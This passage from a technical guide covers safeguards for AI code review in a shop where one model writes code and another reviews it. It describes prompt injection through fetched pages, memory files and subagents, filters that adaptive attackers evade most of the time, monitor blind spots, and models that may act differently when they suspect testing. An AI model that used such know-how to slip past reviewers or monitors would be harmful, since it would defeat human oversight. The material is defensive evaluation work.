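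Loading approved rules doesn't help if the approved version is already wrong. A bad rule can get in through an earlier pull request, and the benchmark of instruction-file changes showed that AI reviewers seldom notice problems in such files. Approved rules can also cause false alarms when a pull request rightly changes a convention, because the reviewer still applies the old one. The simplest solution is to change the rule first, in a separate pull request that a person reads.

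#### Keeping the rules where the author model can't write

In Anthropic's guide to setting up reviews, a team's technical lead writes the reviewer's rules in REVIEW.md, and a pull request can't merge until a code owner (someone responsible for that part of the code) approves it. If the technical lead is the code owner for REVIEW.md, an author model can propose a new rule but can't merge it without the lead's approval. This works only if the reviewer loads the approved version of the file, because a reviewer that takes its rules from the submission will follow the proposed rule before the technical lead has seen it.

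Storing the reviewer's rules in a separate repository that the author model can't change, or in the review service's own settings, is safer still. GitHub administrators make the most important choice, whether Copilot may approve anything, in the settings. But engineers see rules less often when the rules are stored away from the code, so outdated ones may last longer.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, but lets it edit files inside the project without asking the classifier, because people can review those edits later in the version history. If a review rule is stored as an ordinary project file, its protection therefore depends on someone checking the edits.

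An author model that can't edit the rules can still influence the reviewer through code comments, tests and documentation. It can also suggest a bad rule to an engineer, who may paste it into the rules.

#### Screening fetched text

A filter can check text for planted instructions before a model reads it. Auto mode includes a filter that checks the files, web pages and command output going to the author model. When text looks like an attempt to take over the model, the filter adds a warning and passes the text along. The model can therefore still use a page that the filter flagged by mistake, but it also still reads hostile pages.

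Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot collected results for six detection systems. In the original reports, less than 12% of attacks got past each system, but attackers who adjusted their text to the filter got past 78% to 93% of the time. Those attackers could try repeatedly. Someone who leaves a sentence on a public page may not be able to, so a filter probably stops a larger share of casual attempts than these figures suggest.

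This kind of filter also looks for attempts to give orders, not for bad advice. The memory files in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study read like ordinary engineering guidance, and the researchers note that a keyword filter would not have flagged them. A filter also would not stop a page that was written in good faith but is out of date.

#### Hiding fetched text from the reviewer

Without access to the help page, the shop's reviewer would have seen only code missing an important step and a comment that the provider handled that step. If the comment had also been removed, the reviewer would probably have reported the missing step. The author model would then have had to explain the omission, and the engineer might have checked the claim with the provider.

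Auto mode's classifier is protected from injected content because it doesn't see the results of the agent's tools. Text planted in those results can still take over the agent, but the agent's next action must then look safe and authorised to a classifier that never saw the text. This works well when the action is suspicious whatever the reason, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, but less well in code review, where leaving out a step can look like a normal design choice.

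Injected text can also reach an agent through a second agent. When the first agent delegates part of its task, the second may read a hostile page while working on it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check everything the second agent did before its results go back to the first. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. A code reviewer has no equivalent protection if the author model copies a planted claim into a code comment or a stored note.

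A reviewer cut off from outside text can't open the provider's documentation to check whether the code uses the refund function correctly. The shop could give it a saved copy that an engineer has read. GitHub takes a broader approach and runs Copilot's reviewer behind a firewall that restricts its network access by default, except on machines that customers run themselves. The firewall also makes it harder for a misled reviewer to send data out, but it doesn't remove anything already in the repository.

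#### Limiting what an approval can trigger

Planted text will sometimes fool the reviewer, so the remaining defence is to limit the reviewer's authority and access. Findings from Anthropic's Code Review service neither approve nor block a pull request. Srikanth describes Codex's reviewer as an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals. For automated security reviews, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer read-only access and starting with advisory comments.

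According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can also count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can choose which files it covers. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to payment code, tests, instruction files or the settings that control the review. New commits cancel the approval, so the author model can't get one version approved and then merge another.

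Of the five defences, only these limits help against mistaken rules, edited rules and hostile text alike. They prevented the worst outcome in the Google case, where a false approval could not merge anything. But they work only if the person who makes the final decision examines the change. A maintainer who sees that an AI has approved a pull request may review it less carefully, and Lisichkin's planned attack relied on this.

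The limits should also cover comments, labels and other outputs that start further work. In Google's repository, the sorting agent could do little besides comment and add labels, but a comment was enough to start something more powerful. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, instead of an account that other systems treat as a trusted person.

### When a different model helps

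A model from another developer can still follow the same planted sentence, because developers generally train coding models to follow project instructions and consult documentation. Li and colleagues' demonstrations used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The benefit of using a second model depends on how often it resists text that has fooled the first.

Suppose the author model obeys a planted sentence half the time, and the reviewer approves the resulting code 90% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 45% of attempts (0.5 × 0.9). Replacing the reviewer with another developer's model that approves such code only 10% of the time cuts this to 5%. If the new model also approves it 90% of the time, the success rate stays at 45%. Even a 5% rate is not safe against someone who can keep trying, because the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

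Models differ in how they react to such text. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, reassuring remarks misled some models far more often than others. In the memory-file study, the DeepSeek model flagged the more forceful file as an attack in its reasoning in a third of its sessions, but never flagged the milder one. Claude Code's records showed no sign that it flagged either file, but they contained only summaries of its reasoning. Since recognising the attack didn't reliably lead to secure code, a team should judge a second model by the changes it approves after reading such text, not by whether it notices the text is suspicious. A model's score on ordinary bugs doesn't measure how such text affects its approvals.

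## Testing the arrangement with planted faults

Published miss rates don't apply directly to the online shop because they come from other models and other people's code, but the shop can measure its own reviewer. It collects faults made by the author model and comparable faults from other sources, then has the reviewer judge both sets twice, once in its usual workspace and once in one separate from the author model's. This gives four miss rates, one for each combination of fault source and workspace. Comparing them helps show whether the shared model or the shared workspace is causing the misses.

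### Collecting two sets of faults

The author model's faults should be mistakes it made by accident, unlike the errors planted on request in Song's experiment. The shop also can't rely on faults that customers reported, because the reviewer has already missed all of those, or on faults that the reviewer has already caught.

A fairer method is to give the author model old tasks again and check its work with tests it can't see. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, did this with ten coding agents and requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. From each agent, they took 109 implementations that failed the hidden tests and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. The shop also needs correct versions to count false alarms.

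The outside faults can come from engineers, and bugs they wrote before the shop used agents are a good source. The faults can also come from another model, provided it worked without the shop's instruction file and stored notes. Otherwise, false lines in the file or notes would cause faults in both sets and hide the effect the shop wants to measure. The changes in the two sets should be similar in size and kind, because *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that review agents catch fewer bugs in large, mixed pull requests and in bug fixes.

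### Reviewing both sets in both workspaces

The deployed workspace stays as it is on a normal day, with the same prompt, effort level, instruction files and tools. In the separated workspace, the same reviewer gets a recorded copy of the change and the surrounding code, the engineer's request, and a short list of project rules that a person has checked. It doesn't get the instruction file, the stored notes, or the author model's description and comments. The shop mixes the correct changes with the faulty ones and doesn't tell the reviewer who wrote each change.

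A fault counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies that fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules of chip-design code. Llama 3.3 called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but gave the right reason for only 41%.

### Reading the four cells

The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell shows how many of 100 faults the shop's reviewer missed.

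| | Deployed workspace | Separated workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Outside faults | 20 | 22 |
| Author model's own faults | 45 | 30 |

In the deployed workspace, the reviewer caught 80 of 100 outside faults but only 55 of 100 of the author model's own, a gap of 25 points. The 95% interval for that gap is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.25 ± 0.125,

or about 12 to 38 points. The reviewer is clearly worse at finding the author model's faults, but the deployed workspace alone can't show why, because there the two share both a model and their files.

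The gap that remains in the separated workspace suggests an effect of the shared model. That gap is 8 points, with an interval from about −4 to 20, so the shop can't yet distinguish it from zero.

Missed own faults drop from 45 in the shared workspace to 30 in the separate one, which suggests that sharing the workspace causes some of the misses. The outside faults serve as a control, because separating the reviewer might change its performance on all faults. In this example, the separated reviewer misses two more outside faults, perhaps because it lacks a project rule. Adding those two to the drop of 15 attributes about 17 of the 25 points to the shared workspace, so the shop should correct its files before it pays for a different model.

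The reviewer judged the same 100 own faults in both workspaces, so the shop can compare the results fault by fault. Suppose the reviewer caught 19 of them only in the separated workspace and 4 only in the deployed one. The interval for the 15-point drop is then about 6 to 24 points, narrower than the interval of about 2 to 28 points that two unrelated sets of 100 faults would have given.

The 8 points that seem to come from the shared model may have another explanation. An agent usually tests its work before submitting it, so the faults that remain may be hard for anyone to find. The shop can check this by having another developer's model judge both sets in the separated workspace. If that model also misses more of the author model's faults, those faults are probably harder to find.

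OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports part of such a comparison for Codex, which writes and reviews code with the same underlying model. The reviewer found a consistently larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Engineers changed the code after 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on Codex's. The researchers judged the reviewer "similarly effective" on both but acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure whether the model was missing its own errors. Their figures correspond to the deployed column of the table, so we can't tell whether the lower rates on Codex's code come from a shared blind spot, shared files or harder bugs.

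A small gap is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low. A reviewer that misses 80% of each set has no gap but is still nearly useless. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, seven of the ten reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations.

If the shop uses two reviewers, the same records show how much their misses overlap. Suppose one misses 45 of the author model's 100 faults and the other misses 40. If the reviewers were independent, about 18 faults would be missed by both (45 × 40 ÷ 100), so 30 shared misses would clearly indicate correlation. Nogueira and colleagues used this calculation for programs and analysed ordinary and edge cases separately so that a few difficult inputs wouldn't dominate the result.

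### How many faults are enough

With 25 faults in each set instead of 100, the interval for the 25-point gap would run from about 0 to 50. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many faults. The shop would need about 290 faults in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between miss rates of 20% and 30%, so a small team can look only for large problems.

Reviewing the same fault repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing new faults. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested several ways of running AI review on eight cases with a planted defect, running each method three times per case. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a difference that looked statistically significant (p = 0.017). But repeated runs of a case usually had the same outcome, so the 24 results were not independent. When Kwon analyzed the results by case instead of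 by run, p rose to 0.0625 and the difference was no longer significant. The shop faces the same problem if a dozen of its faults come from the false line about cents, because the reviewer will probably catch all of them or miss all of them.

A reviewer with a perfect score may also still miss some faults. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n, so a reviewer that catches all 100 planted faults could still have a miss rate as high as 3%. With 20 faults, the upper limit is about 15%. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 buggy programs. The upper limit on its miss rate is 1.9% by this rule and 2.4% by the paper's slightly different method.

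These limits apply only to faults like those in the test. They also assume that the trials are independent, which is why Kwon declined to treat such a limit as a bound on the real error rate.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer can catch every planted fault by rejecting everything. The agent that accepted none of the 157 buggy programs also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 of its reviews, it wrote its own fix and ran only that, not the program it was supposed to judge.

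Mahmud's results show that a miss rate can be misleading by itself. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% versus 3.5%), but it rejected 59% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Across all twelve models, false alarms were 5.5 times as common as misses.

Youden's J summarizes a reviewer's performance as the share of faults caught minus the share of correct changes rejected. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that rejects correct and faulty changes equally often. None of Cuadron and Gupta's ten reviewers scored above 0.15. The three strictest rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

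The number of false alarms also depends on how many changes are correct. At the shop, 900 of every 1,000 changes are correct and 100 are faulty. A reviewer that catches 80 of the faulty changes but rejects 10% of the correct ones raises 90 false alarms, more than one for each fault it finds. The shop should count false alarms in both workspaces, because a reviewer without the project's rules may object to things those rules allow.

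### Planting a fault in each shared channel

The four cells can show that the workspace matters, but not which part of it is responsible. To find out, the shop plants a fault in one channel at a time, using a disposable copy of the repository that has no customer data and can't merge into the real one. The author model does several tasks that the fault affects. The reviewer checks the work, then checks it again with a correct version of that channel. If it misses the resulting errors the first time and catches them the second, the channel is a common cause of the author's errors and the reviewer's failure to catch them.

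| Channel | Planted fault | Evidence that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Within 30 days of the order" | The shop's returns page counts from delivery |
| Request | No mention of discount codes | Existing orders use them |
| Instruction file | "User IDs are never reused" | The account code reuses them |
| Code comment | "The caller has already checked the amount" | The caller doesn't check it |
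| Test | Expects a refund of shipping charges | The written policy excludes them |
| Saved web page | Last year's refund limit | The provider's current documentation |

The last column matters because it isn't fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error that nothing contradicts. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into research papers and checked that a reader could detect each one, for instance by comparing a number in the summary with a table. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked only to review the papers, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the claims. The shop should therefore test with its everyday prompt, since a special instruction to look for errors could make the reviewer seem better than it normally is.

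A reviewer that catches a wrong sentence may still miss wrong code. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) planted faults in the documentation, the code or both for 456 Java methods and changed nothing else. Seven models detected 67% to 94% of the documentation faults, but detection fell by 21 to 43 percentage points when only the code was wrong. Ulfat and colleagues also tested the unchanged methods to measure false alarms. The shop needs the same two controls, one copy with a fault only in the code and one with no planted fault.

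The test should include separate trials for missing lines. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents looking for deficiencies in software proposals did worst on omissions, meeting only 22.8% of the criteria on average. Misleading comments may have a smaller effect. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models given comments that described the buggy behaviour fixed bugs about as well as they did without them, or slightly worse.

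### How planted-fault tests mislead

Fixed examples can make a reviewer look better than it is if it normally judges its own work in the same conversation, because the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured mostly disappears with another model's code. If the shop's reviewer works in the author model's conversation, the author model has to produce each test fault in that conversation, rather than the tester pasting in a stored example.

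Planted faults also tend to be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had made by changing a single operator. The difference was much larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), where a score combining precision and recall fell from 0.847 on artificial bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The artificial bugs in that study were short, familiar and unambiguous.

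Real bugs also vary in how hard they are to find. The best agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of the known defects, while the best in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found well over half. A miss rate is therefore of little use without a description of the faults the reviewer was tested on. Planted faults work better for comparing two arrangements than for predicting how many real faults a reviewer will miss.

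Wrong labels can make a reviewer appear to have a blind spot it doesn't have. Mahmud began with 120 designs and found that six modules labeled buggy were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels on their 90 patches and changed 11. A person should check every fault the reviewer misses and a sample of those it catches, because correcting only the misses can only make the reviewer look better.

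The scoring also needs to be tested. Kwon's first method, scoring by hand, counted six findings in four empty reviews. Alharbi used a model to decide whether each review had found an error, and a person agreed with 92.1% of a sample of 63 decisions. If the shop's scoring program is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, the 25-point gap would appear as about 21 points. Errors that affect one set more than the other, such as trouble matching comments in another language, could create a gap where none exists. Before the real test, the shop can run the program on empty reviews and on reviews with invented findings.

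A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave differently. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their study may sometimes have inferred that they had not taken an action presented as their own. The shop can make its test less obvious by placing a few faults among many ordinary pull requests and avoiding names such as "planted_bug". It should also compare the results with faults that turn up later in normal work, since the model may still recognize the test.

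### What 1,053 testers missed

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of people and auto mode, its automated check on single actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command would not run even if approved.

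The testers caught the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked it in 800 sessions where the testers approved it, while the testers stopped it in only 6 sessions where auto mode allowed it. Therefore, both missed it in 110 sessions.

If auto mode and the testers had missed dangerous commands independently, about 100 would have got past both (1,053 × 0.864 × 0.110). The actual figure was 110, which is close to independence. But auto mode alone missed 116, so adding a tester would have stopped only six more. The testers did not share auto mode's training or instructions, but this independence added little protection because they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

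The experiment doesn't show that auto mode is independent of the agent it supervises. The vendor, not the agent, supplied the dangerous commands, and the test had no comparable set of the agent's own mistakes. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, but the real cases may have been harder.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw, so the 1,053 results may include many repeats of a few commands. The main difference is large enough that these doubts probably don't reverse it for routine permission requests. They are a stronger reason not to apply the exact percentages elsewhere, especially to an engineer who reads a finished change carefully. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends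 that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Acting on a disagreement

A failing case is the most useful thing the reviewer can supply when it objects to a change. For the returns code, that would be an order placed on 1 March, delivered on 10 March and returned on 5 April, along with the line of the request that requires the shop to accept the return. The author model can run the case and either fix the code or show that the reviewer misread the request.

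Repeating the objection without such detail is much less effective. Cuadron and Gupta told two models only that their work had failed, and repeated this after each unsuccessful repair. The share of faults repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once was about as effective as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

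The author model shouldn't accept every objection either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts and repaired 21 that had failed but broke 6 that had passed. When it reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's drafts, the results were worse than with no review. The shop should therefore rerun all the tests after each revision and keep the earlier version until the new one passes.

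If the author model and the reviewer agree on what the code does but disagree on what the request means, the engineer who wrote the request should decide at once. More rounds between the models can't reveal what the engineer intended. For other disputes, a fixed limit on rounds is enough, as in Witchel's protocol. Auto mode similarly turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

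Even when both models agree, a person should still approve changes to payment code, permissions, tests and the review rules, along with anything the shop can't easily undo. A person should also approve work that depends on a channel where the reviewer missed the planted fault.

The shop should also have an engineer examine a random sample of the changes that both models approved, because the models won't disagree about a fault they both miss. If the engineer finds no faults in a sample of 60, the rate of faulty approvals could still be about 5%, even if the engineer notices every fault in the sample.

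These requests have to be few enough for people to take seriously. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans and permission requests aren't equally likely to contain problems, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. Still, an engineer who receives one specific question a day will probably examine it more closely than one who clicks through fifty.

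### Repeating the test

The results apply to one combination of models, prompts, files and tools. The shop should repeat the four-cell test when it changes either model, and the relevant planted-fault test when it changes a channel. It should also repeat the tests on a regular schedule, because a vendor can update a service without changing its name. The shop should record which version answered, if the vendor reveals it. Song recorded only the models requested, so the exact versions behind some of those results are uncertain. Anthropic warned that its comparison with Codex's reviewer might already be out of date, because OpenAI had released a new version the week before.

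Each repeat of the test needs some new faults. If an engineer rewrites the review instructions to catch the faults the reviewer missed, a better score on the same faults shows only that the rewrite worked for those. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked auto mode for Anthropic, therefore kept one set of attacks secret. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

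A monthly check can be smaller than the original test. With 30 of the author model's faults and a miss rate of 30%, the 95% interval extends about 16 percentage points in each direction, so the check can detect a sharp drop in the reviewer's detection rate but not a gradual decline. If the result is surprising, the shop can run the full test before it lets the reviewer approve any more payment code.
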